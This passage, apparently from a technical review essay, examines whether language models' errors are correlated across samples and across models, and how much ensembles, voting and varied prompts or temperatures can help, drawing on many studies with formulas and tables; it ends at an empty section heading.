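The coefficients for quality and diversity are both positive on every test, so more diverse drafts were associated with better results when quality stayed the same. The coefficient for quality was 1.4 to 3.2 times as large as the one for diversity. That ratio depends on the pool of models. Specialists do poorly outside their field, so quality varies widely in a pool of specialists. Among models of similar accuracy, a standard deviation of quality would be a much smaller change, and diversity would matter relatively more.

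Mixing did win in a few cases. When Li and colleagues combined the three tests without telling the system which test each question came from, they had to pick one model for all of Self-MoA's drafts. The programming model, the best choice, scored 59.69%. Two mixtures of the programming and mathematics models scored 59.86% and 60.04%, only 0.17 and 0.35 points higher.

The gain was larger in a sequential version of Self-MoA, in which the aggregator reads a few drafts at a time and carries its best answer forward. After 30 drafts from Qwen2-7B on MMLU-redux, adding drafts from Llama-3.1-8B, which is about equally accurate, raised accuracy by around 2%. Adding drafts from DeepSeek-Coder, which is about 5% worse on this test, lowered it by more than 1.5%. With only six drafts, an even split between Qwen and Llama scored 70.73%, compared with 69.01% for six from Qwen and 71.27% for six from Llama.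 These models all date from 2024, and a fair comparison needs models of matched quality. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) has since tested such models.

Accuracy also depends on how well the system selects or merges the drafts. In the 90–70–70 example, at least one model is right on 99.1% of questions, so the weaker models add right answers that the vote fails to use. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026) proposes that a diverse team does better than copies of one model if the quality of this last step is above a certain threshold, and worse if it is below. That would explain why the published comparisons contradict each other, and why same-model teams have tended to win when an aggregator merges the drafts into one answer.

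### Making one model more varied

If quality matters most but diversity also helps, the natural next step is to keep the strongest model and vary its answers more. Researchers do this by changing the prompt, adding ideas to it, or sampling at different temperatures.

In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 100 solutions per task from GPT-4o-mini on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. With one fixed prompt, at least one of the 100 solutions was right on 82.1% of tasks. Varying the problem-solving instructions raised this to 89.9%. Assigning the model different roles, such as "mentor" or "innovator", gave only 82.6%, and inserting grammatical but irrelevant text gave 81.6%.

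They also had a model propose ideas and added a different one to the prompt for each attempt. Ideas directly relevant to the question helped most. Unrelated ideas, such as flavours for a baking recipe, did not help, and neither did repeating the question word for word. A useful change to the prompt has to lead the model to a different approach without distracting it from the task.

These gains are in pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model never solves a problem with its usual prompt but solves it 20% of the time with another. If 100 attempts are split evenly between the two prompts, at least one will almost certainly be right, but only about a tenth will be, so a majority vote will probably choose a wrong answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues found, in both theory and experiment, that the benefit of varied prompts can disappear under majority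 voting.

Mixed temperatures have a similar limitation. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models on tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. For nearly every question, the chance of success peaked at one temperature and fell on either side. Splitting the attempts between two temperatures typically beats using one only if the questions have no good temperature in common, but most of them shared one. For some numbers of samples, the best possible mix was about 10% better than any fixed temperature. Its advantage over a single temperature tuned to the number of samples was much smaller, and a single tuned temperature is far easier to set up. These results are also for pass@k.

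In one mathematics competition, the choice of model affected a voting system's score far more than the choice of prompts. The competition had 50 olympiad-level problems and a five-hour limit on one graphics processor. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, entered a system that took a weighted vote over eight attempts by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. With one prompt, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Three mixtures of four prompts, with each prompt suggesting a different strategy such as trying small cases or working backwards, scored 40, 40 and 38. Scores with the single prompt ranged from 34 to 42, so these differences are within the noise, although Nitarach concludes that more diversity means worse performance. Replacing the model with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, again with eight attempts, reduced the average to 31.0.

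Researchers disagree about whether such changes make a model's errors more independent. *Beyond Consensus* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) tested one model on versions of each problem that were reworded without changing the meaning. Zhang and colleagues cite it for the finding that varied inputs do not raise the ceiling on majority voting because "error correlations are identical".

The finding was originally part of an argument for varying the prompts given to one model. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss replace the vote with an aggregator that reads the full reasoning behind each answer. They report that it can combine correct steps from attempts that a vote would discard, and sometimes finds the right answer even when every attempt agrees on a wrong one. With this aggregator, one model given reworded problems outperformed pools of different models in science, competition mathematics and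 programming. Rewording therefore seems to have changed the reasoning in useful ways, even though it did not change the pattern of right and wrong answers.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, tested five models on 12 benchmarks and found that using several prompt templates instead of one lowered the correlation between attempts in 55 of the 60 combinations, by 16% on average. In their analysis, K attempts with correlation c are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)c) independent votes, which can never exceed 1/c, however many attempts are made. If c is 0.5, for example, the limit is two independent votes, and lowering c by 16% raises it to about 2.4.

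The two results may differ because a new template can change how a model approaches a problem, while a faithful rewording mostly doesn't. Giving one model different roles produced similarly uneven results in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic judged whether evidence supported a claim. The errors of the advocate and the expert had a correlation of 0.86 across all the datasets. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's, at 0.52 overall and about 0.3 to 0.4 on the two datasets where the roles differed most. But the advocate and the expert could still outvote the sceptic, so the sceptic's greater independence often made no difference to the result.

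## The case that models share their errors, so neither method adds much

Researchers who expect little gain from either method argue that a second model often gives the same wrong answer as the first, and that taking more samples from either model repeats the error.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Most of their data came from models' multiple-choice answers published on two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They left out the other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

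| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 42.3% | 60% |
| Rate if models chose wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options and most of Hugging Face's have nine.

The 60% figure matters for voting because it is roughly the rate at which the two weaker models in the earlier 90–70–70 example stop helping, even before accounting for any tendency to fail on the same questions.

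Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on wrong answers. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on HELM, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 on Hugging Face. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement was 13.5 points higher on HELM and 5 points higher on Hugging Face. The effects of accuracy remained after controlling for developer, so choosing accurate models from different companies does not avoid shared errors.

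Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A user who picks models from different companies could therefore still end up with near-copies.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well applicants suited jobs. The researchers simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were independent. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs. Even so, firms hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike.

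### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws an answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models that have the same accuracies as the pair and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is 0.28. Independent models score 0. Unlike the error correlation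 used so far, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, and in each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Both studies compare real models with hypothetical ones that, when wrong, are equally likely to pick any wrong option. But real questions often have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the right one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on what the researcher counts as independent and on which models and questions are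 compared. Shared wrong answers make a vote less accurate whatever their cause, but if the cause is tempting wrong options, building models differently may not help.

More similar mistakes also need not mean more joint failures. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the share of questions that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models are each wrong on 40% of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both fail on 23.2% of questions, so the second model is right on 42% of the first one's errors. If two better models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both fail on 6.4%, so the second is right on 36% of the first one's errors. In the better pair, the second model therefore corrects a smaller share of a smaller number of errors.

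Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to explain why pairing models from different families helped so little. They tested pairs drawn from 15 downloadable models on true and false claims, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from different families.

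### Forecasting errors

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, based on earlier research rather than these questions.

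The questions had closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence, and without them the average correlation was 0.78. This filter misses any question whose outcome only one or two models had learned, and it probably removes some that were just easy. But learned outcomes are unlikely to explain the high correlation, because if only one model had learned an outcome, its errors would tend to be less like the others'.

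The way Spiro calculates the errors is a bigger problem, because each model's error includes the outcome, which is the same for both. Suppose two forecasters ignore the question and each pick a random number around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half of the outcomes are "yes", their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. A fair comparison with people would need human forecasts on the same questions, scored in the same way.

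Averaging the three models would still help little. If their errors vary equally, a correlation of 0.77 means that averaging reduces the variance by only about 15%. The outcomes were at least partly predictable, since the Metaculus crowd had an average squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 for the best model, though people could follow the news while a question was open. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging cannot remove errors that are all in the same direction.

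### Few effective models, but many right answers

Nee, Zhong and Ni (September 2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured shared errors on a test of whether models keep or change their answers under pressure. The figures below are for the models' first answers, before any pressure. The effective number is K/(1 + (K − 1)c), the formula given earlier for correlated votes.

| | Seven published models | Three small models run locally |
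|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.285 | 0.340 |
| Effective number of models | 2.58 | 1.79 |
| Best single model | 95.3% | 78.8% |
| Most common answer (ties count as wrong) | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Vote weighted by past reliability | 96.2% | 79.7% |
| Oracle accuracy | 99.8% | 90.3% |

The simple vote did worse than the best model in both groups, as expected under the third view. But at least one of the seven published models was right on 99.8% of the questions, so shared errors can't be the main reason the vote failed. The seven models ranged in accuracy from about 63% to 95%, and the vote counted them equally. When each model's vote was weighted by its reliability on other questions in the same subject, the combined score was about one point higher than the best model's.

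Models with a similar effective number can fail together much more often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.391, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent models. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test if their errors were independent. In half of these shared errors, the models labelled an item a contradiction when the answer key did not.

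### Where shared errors could come from

The evidence that models share errors is stronger than the evidence about why they do, because most studies compare finished language models that differ in many ways at once.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), an older study of 82 image classifiers, came closer to separating the causes. Its main comparison used models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in quality would not distort the results. The paper compared ResNet-50, a standard model, with increasingly different models and measured the share of images that only one of the two got right. That share was smallest when the models differed only in their random starting values. It grew with changes to the training settings, then the architecture, then the training objective, and was largest when the training data changed. ResNet-50 was 76.5%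 accurate and ALIGN, trained on different data with a different objective, was 75.5% accurate, but together they reached 83.4%.

That result suggests that language models fail together partly because their developers train them on much of the same text. The most dissimilar pairs differed in both data and method, so the comparison does not fully separate the two. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested shared data more directly in *Picking on the Same Person*, using standard datasets from fairness research. They found that systems that shared training data were reliably more likely to fail the same individuals. Neither experiment used today's large language models.

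The evidence that language models share errors because they learn from the same text is indirect. Training text contains many factual errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites several studies in which models repeated them. Spiro found that the models' average bias across five subjects closely followed the bias in human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release (a correlation of 0.87). This is consistent with models learning human biases from text, but five subjects are too few to be confident.

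Goel and colleagues tested whether architecture makes a difference. Falcon models come in two designs, the usual transformer and an alternative called Mamba. The table gives the CAPA between each Falcon design and transformers of similar size from Llama and Mistral, before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
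| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may affect how similar models are less than data and later training do. Before tuning, Falcon's transformer and Falcon Mamba were the most similar pair, despite their different designs. But both before and after tuning, Falcon's transformer was more than twice as similar to the other companies' transformers as Falcon Mamba was. Since this comparison covers only one model family, architecture could matter more than they suggest.

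Every kind of pair in the table also became more alike after instruction tuning. Across the 130 models, similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models than among untuned ones. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data, but they did not test this by varying the data. But later training can also remove shared errors. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, it reduces some common misconceptions that models pick up from text.

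Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites work in which models trained this way inherit and amplify the lack of variety in the model that wrote the text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) warns that using text from several models may not help, because different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Both papers are about similar answers in general, and neither shows that training on another model's text causes models to share mistakes on questions with a right answer, although it plausibly does.

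Some errors that models appear to share are mistakes in the test's answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used the pattern of models' answers to flag suspicious test items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer key, compared with 3% of the others. New tests often copy such mistakes from older ones.

Even a few wrong answer keys can make models with independent errors look very similar. This can happen, for example, when two models each spread their errors evenly over three wrong options and 5% of the answer keys are wrong.

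| True accuracy of each model | Measured error correlation | Same answer when both are marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 37% |
| 90% | 0.29 | 78% |

When a question's answer key is wrong, good models give the true answer and are all marked wrong together. This alone would make measured agreement rise with accuracy, as it did in both large studies. But wrong keys probably don't explain the whole rise. Such questions should look very hard, because most models are marked wrong on them, yet Goel and colleagues found CAPA only slightly higher on the hardest questions than on the rest.

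The order of the answer options can also create misleading patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which persisted when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Much of the remaining structure came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicate models, so a few unusual models can create an apparent pattern across a whole pool.

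### How low the error can go

Whatever the cause, shared errors limit how much more models can help. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the limit for true-or-false questions. They give each model j a hidden score on each question:

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j.

U is the same for every model and can represent how easy the question is, while ξ_j is specific to model j. U and the ξ_j are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ. A model is wrong when its score falls below Φ⁻¹(ε), where ε is its error rate and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x.

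As the number of models grows, the individual terms average out and only U matters. Most of the models are wrong when √ρ U is below Φ⁻¹(ε), which happens with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ).

Under these assumptions, no way of combining the answers can reduce the error rate below this floor. For models that are each wrong 20% of the time, the floor is 3.0% if ρ is 0.2, 12.8% if ρ is 0.55 and 18.8% if ρ is 0.9. Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.55 for 12 models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Because ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, a value of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.33 for models of this accuracy. So with this moderate error correlation, a large ensemble can still remove about a third of the errors, but no more.

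If errors were independent, the best group of a given size would be the most accurate models. When they are correlated, Turkmen and colleagues instead add one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers give the most new information about the right answer. If a model's errors do not depend on whether the right answer is true or false, the new information is

(information from its answers) − (overlap with the chosen models' answers) + (dependence between its errors and theirs).

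The last term looks odd because it raises the score when errors are correlated, but an exact copy of a model that is 80% accurate shows why it is needed. On evenly balanced questions, the copy's answers carry 0.28 bits of information about the right answer. They overlap completely with the original's answers, which subtracts 1 bit, and the dependence between the two models' errors adds 0.72 bits. The total is zero, which is correct because a copy adds no information. Without the last term, the score would be −0.72. The overlap penalty alone is too large because accurate models agree largely by being right, and a method that uses only this penalty tends to choose weak models.

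Turkmen and colleagues turned each exam question into two yes-or-no questions, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. They used 80% of the questions to choose models and learn how to combine them, and tested the groups on the other 20%. On MedMCQA, their best group of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, their best group of six had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9%. With the method that used only the overlap penalty, the third model chosen on MedMCQA was GPT-4.1-nano, which is only 66.8% accurate, and the error rate then levelled off at around 17.3%.

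Choosing models by information worked better than choosing them by accuracy, but neither gained much over one good model. In one run, GPT-5-chat alone got 16.9% of the MedMCQA questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 alone got 15.0% of the MMLU questions wrong. Combining five or six well-chosen models lowered these error rates by less than one percentage point.

With still more models, the error rate on MMLU rose again, reaching about 17.1% with all 13. That rise comes from having too few labelled questions, not from shared errors. The combining rule uses those questions to learn which answer is more likely for each pattern of responses, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, while the rule had only 8,000 questions to learn from.

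## Are errors more independent across models than across samples?

Samples from one model are independent on any single question, but their errors can still coincide over a whole test. The gain from combining answers depends on how often errors coincide, so a fair comparison between repeated sampling and combining different models has to use error correlations over a whole test.

### Why samples from one model have correlated errors

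Suppose a model is right with probability p(q) on question q, and let p̄ be its average accuracy. Two samples are both right on question q with probability p(q)², so over the whole test they are both right at a rate equal to the average of p². If their results were unrelated across questions, the rate would be p̄². The difference between the two is the variance of p. A single right-or-wrong result has a variance of p̄(1 − p̄), so

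correlation within a model = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

For one sample from each of two models, A and B, the chance that both are right on question q is p_A(q)p_B(q). The covariance of the two sets of probabilities therefore replaces the variance:

correlation between models = Cov(p_A, p_B) / √(p̄_A(1 − p̄_A) p̄_B(1 − p̄_B)).

The table gives the probabilities for two equally accurate models on four questions.

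| Question | Model A is right | Model B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.625 |

For A, the average of p_A² is 0.5625 and the square of the average p_A is 0.3906, so the variance is 0.1719. Dividing the variance by 0.625 × 0.375 gives a correlation of 0.73 between two samples from A, and the correlation between two samples from B is the same. The average of p_A × p_B is 0.5, so the covariance between A and B is 0.1094. Dividing that by 0.625 × 0.375 gives a correlation of 0.47 between A and B.

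Two samples from A are both wrong 31.25% of the time, compared with 25% for one sample from each model. If each question has two options, a majority vote over any odd number of A's samples is right 62.5% of the time, since the vote on question 3 is right only half the time. A vote over many samples split evenly between A and B is right 75% of the time, because each model's correct answers make up for the other's errors on questions 2 and 3. Neither method helps with question 4.

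By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance can't exceed the geometric mean of the two variances. The correlation between two models therefore can't exceed the geometric mean of their within-model correlations, which can't exceed the ordinary average. So for any pair of models, errors are at least as independent across the models as they are, on average, within them, though the size of the difference has to be measured.

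For one model in the pair, though, resampling can still give less correlated errors than adding the other model. Suppose a steady model is always right on one question and always wrong on another, while an erratic model is right 80% of the time on the first and 20% on the second. Across these questions, the correlation between errors is 0.36 for two samples from the erratic model, 0.6 for one sample from each model, and 1 for two samples from the steady model.

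The correlation between two models can be low because the models differ in which questions are hard for them, or because both are erratic on the same questions. In the second case, adding a second model helps little more than taking more samples from the first. The correlation between models equals the geometric mean of the within-model correlations multiplied by r, the correlation between the models' success probabilities. In the four-question example, r is 0.64. In Chen's test of models of matched quality, the correlations were 0.80 within models and 0.42 between them, which implies an r of about 0.5, so those models did differ in which questions were hard for them.

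Fortuna and Bertalanič used their numerical estimates to check whether samples are independent on a single question. They subtracted the average error for each question and run from every estimate and correlated what was left for pairs of samples from the same model. The correlations were between −0.010 and 0.032, as expected for independent draws. When they subtracted only the average for each question, the correlation rose to as much as 0.65 in one model, because some of its runs used a different version of the prompt.

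### How many independent answers a group is worth

The formula given earlier for the effective number of answers comes from comparing two variances. If k answers have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent answers has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

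The correlations in the table below come from Fortuna and Bertalanič's three sets of questions, and the last two columns show the formula's results for 30 answers.

| Questions | Correlation within a model | Correlation between models | 30 samples are worth | 30 models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 Fermi questions | 0.906 | 0.591 | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| 500 Science Olympiad questions | 0.887 | 0.557 | 1.12 | 1.75 |
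| 15 questions about objects in containers | 0.733 | 0.368 | 1.35 | 2.57 |

Errors here are clearly more independent across models than across samples from one model, but on the Fermi questions, combining 30 equally good models still helps less than combining two independent estimators would. The last row is much less certain than the others because it is based on only 15 questions.

Part of the correlation between models comes from a shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. All 15 models did this on the Fermi questions, with the crossover at around two million. This tendency explained a median of only 17% of the variance in a model's average error from question to question. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed its effect, they still found a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 between the models' average errors, depending on how they treated extreme values.

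The effective number describes the average of numerical errors. It can mislead when applied to votes, because a vote depends on whether the model's most likely answer is right, and the correlation does not measure that. Suppose a model taking a two-option test is always right on half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is 80% and its within-model correlation is 0.25, so its samples are equivalent to at most 1/0.25, or four, independent ones. But a vote over enough samples gets every question right, since the right answer is always the more likely one. If the model is instead right 40% of the time on the harder half, its samples are equivalent to at most 2.3 independent ones, but voting with enough samples lowers its accuracy from 70% to 50%.

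### One model run 100 times and 24 models run once

Ali (2026), in *Stochastic Sampling is Epistemically Shallow*, compared running one model 100 times at a temperature of 1 with running 24 models once each at a temperature of 0. Ali looked for groups of questions that were answered right or wrong together, as might happen if they all required the same piece of knowledge.

The test starts from a table with a row for each run and a column for each question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. Two questions are highly correlated if the same runs get both right. The eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix measure how much of the variation is shared between questions. If no questions were correlated and the number of runs were unlimited, every eigenvalue would be 1.

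With a limited number of runs, some questions seem to move together by chance, which spreads the eigenvalues out. The mathematicians Marchenko and Pastur worked out how far. In a large table of unrelated entries, the largest eigenvalue should be close to

(1 + √γ)²,

where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of runs. For Llama-3-8B, Ali kept the 173 questions that the model got right in between 5% and 95% of 100 runs. The limit is then 5.36, and the largest eigenvalue was 4.97, so the test found no group of questions moving together.

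Ali originally reported at most one eigenvalue above the limit within any single model and four across the 24 models, and concluded that "only a diverse ensemble surfaces what a model does not know". Ali has since revised and retitled the paper, withdrawing most of that conclusion.

For single models, no eigenvalue exceeded the limit in any of the 12 sets of runs with separately drawn answers. This result was almost inevitable, because a model's knowledge is the same in every run, so missing knowledge can't make two questions go right together in some runs and wrong together in others. When Ali gave every question in a run the same random seed, which fixes the random numbers used for sampling, the largest eigenvalue for Qwen2.5-7B was 10.0 against a limit of 2.69, because the shared random numbers pushed many answers in the same run toward the same letter. Giving every question in a run the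 same worked examples had a similar but weaker effect. The test can also miss small groups. In simulations, it detected a group of nine related questions at most a quarter of the time.

The test also cannot detect the correlation derived above, because it compares each question's result in a run with that question's own average. This removes the differences in difficulty that make a model's errors coincide across a set of questions. In the four-question example, the test would treat samples from A as unrelated, even though their errors have a correlation of 0.73.

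The original limit was the wrong standard for the 24 models because stronger models get more questions right, and this alone makes results on any two questions correlated. The revised paper therefore compares the real eigenvalues with those of simulated models that differ only in overall skill. Most of the excess came from the preference for certain answer letters described earlier. When Ali counted a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in all four rotations of the options, the remaining excess was borderline at the 5% significance level.

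A smaller comparison in the revised paper gives better evidence that other models add information. Ali tried to predict which of a model's answers to 500 MMLU questions were right, using either the level of agreement among 100 of the model's own samples or the number of large models from other families, out of two, that gave the same answer. Each score in the table is the probability that the predictor ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

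| Model whose errors are predicted | 100 of its own samples | Two other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.653 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.699 | 0.820 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.677 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.759 | 0.813 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.809 | 0.801 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, asking the two other models cost about 1/22 as much as drawing 100 samples. But Ali chose the largest model available from each family. A typical pair from the pool scored only 0.671 for Qwen2.5-7B, not significantly better than Qwen2.5-7B's own samples. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the quality of the other models. Ali also ran this comparison after seeing the main results, and only on small models.

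### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers studied this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides the output. In the 1980s, Eckhardt and Lee used the argument above to show that separately written programs would still fail together if some inputs were harder than others. Littlewood and Miller extended it to teams using different methods, where a covariance replaces the variance. The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative, so programs written by different methods could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent, which isn't possible for samples from a single model.

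Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest-style problems, in five languages and from three kinds of prompt. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are independent, both will fail the same F₁F₂/T tests on average. The actual overlap was higher by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. It was greater for two programs from the same model than for two from different models, by 0.36 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases. Changing the kind of prompt made almost no difference.

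They then simulated majority votes among three or five programs. A group counts as reliable on a problem if its vote passes every test. The "gain realised" in the table is the group's improvement over its average member, as a share of the improvement it would have had if its programs failed independently.

| Group | Gain realised | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Three programs, same model | 27% | 0.92 |
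| Three programs, different models | 44% | 0.90 |
| Five programs, same model | 24% | 0.94 |
| Five programs, different models | 44% | 0.91 |

Groups from different models gained more from voting, but groups from the same model were more reliable. The same-model groups were probably more reliable because Nogueira and colleagues first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. More of the strong models' programs passed, so strong models probably supplied more of the same-model groups. The gain from voting is therefore a fairer measure of independence than reliability is, though neither shows whether a mixed group beats its best member. The same-model groups could also include programs in different languages, which makes them more varied than plain repeated samples.

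*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write the same missile-interception program. The new study used AI coding agents instead, tools that let a language model write and test code by itself. Of 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

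Using a different agent made little difference. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%). Each combination produced only one program, so the experiment does not include repeated samples. Many of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

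Voting helped despite the shared mistakes. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the first average. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures.

### Sixteen models on a task without a right answer

When a task has no single right answer, researchers can compare how varied the answers are but not how often they are wrong. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 15 fictional psychotherapy cases. Each model wrote about each case 30 times, and 7,082 texts remained after the researchers removed faulty ones.

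They measured variety with the Vendi score. A program rates the similarity of every pair of texts, with 1 for identical meaning, and arranges the ratings in a matrix. After dividing the matrix by the number of texts, the program finds its eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to one. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

For 16 texts, the diversity score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they have nothing in common. Texts from the 16 models scored 1.69 on average, and 16 texts from a single model scored 1.43.

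The difference of 0.26 is probably an underestimate. The prompt listed ten schools of therapy in an order that changed between runs. All 16 models in a run received the same order, but the texts from a single model came from different runs, so the changing order added to their variety.

The Vendi score is not comparable with the effective number calculated from error correlations. If every pair among 16 texts had a similarity of 0.9, which is close to the average in this study, the Vendi score would be 1.76, while the correlation formula would give 1.10 for the same value. Much of the similarity between the texts also has nothing to do with judgement, since all the models described the same case in the same required format.

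It is doubtful whether the score captures differences in interpretation. The clinician who wrote the cases designed seven of them to allow several readings, and these scored 1.675. Six others, designed so that using a single shared approach would lead to a poor reading, scored 1.695. Either the score misses such differences or the cases did not differ as intended, which is possible because nobody independently checked the clinician's labels. The study shows that 16 models wrote slightly more varied texts than one model did, but it does not show that their errors would be more independent on questions with a right answer.

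### Why diversity scores can mislead

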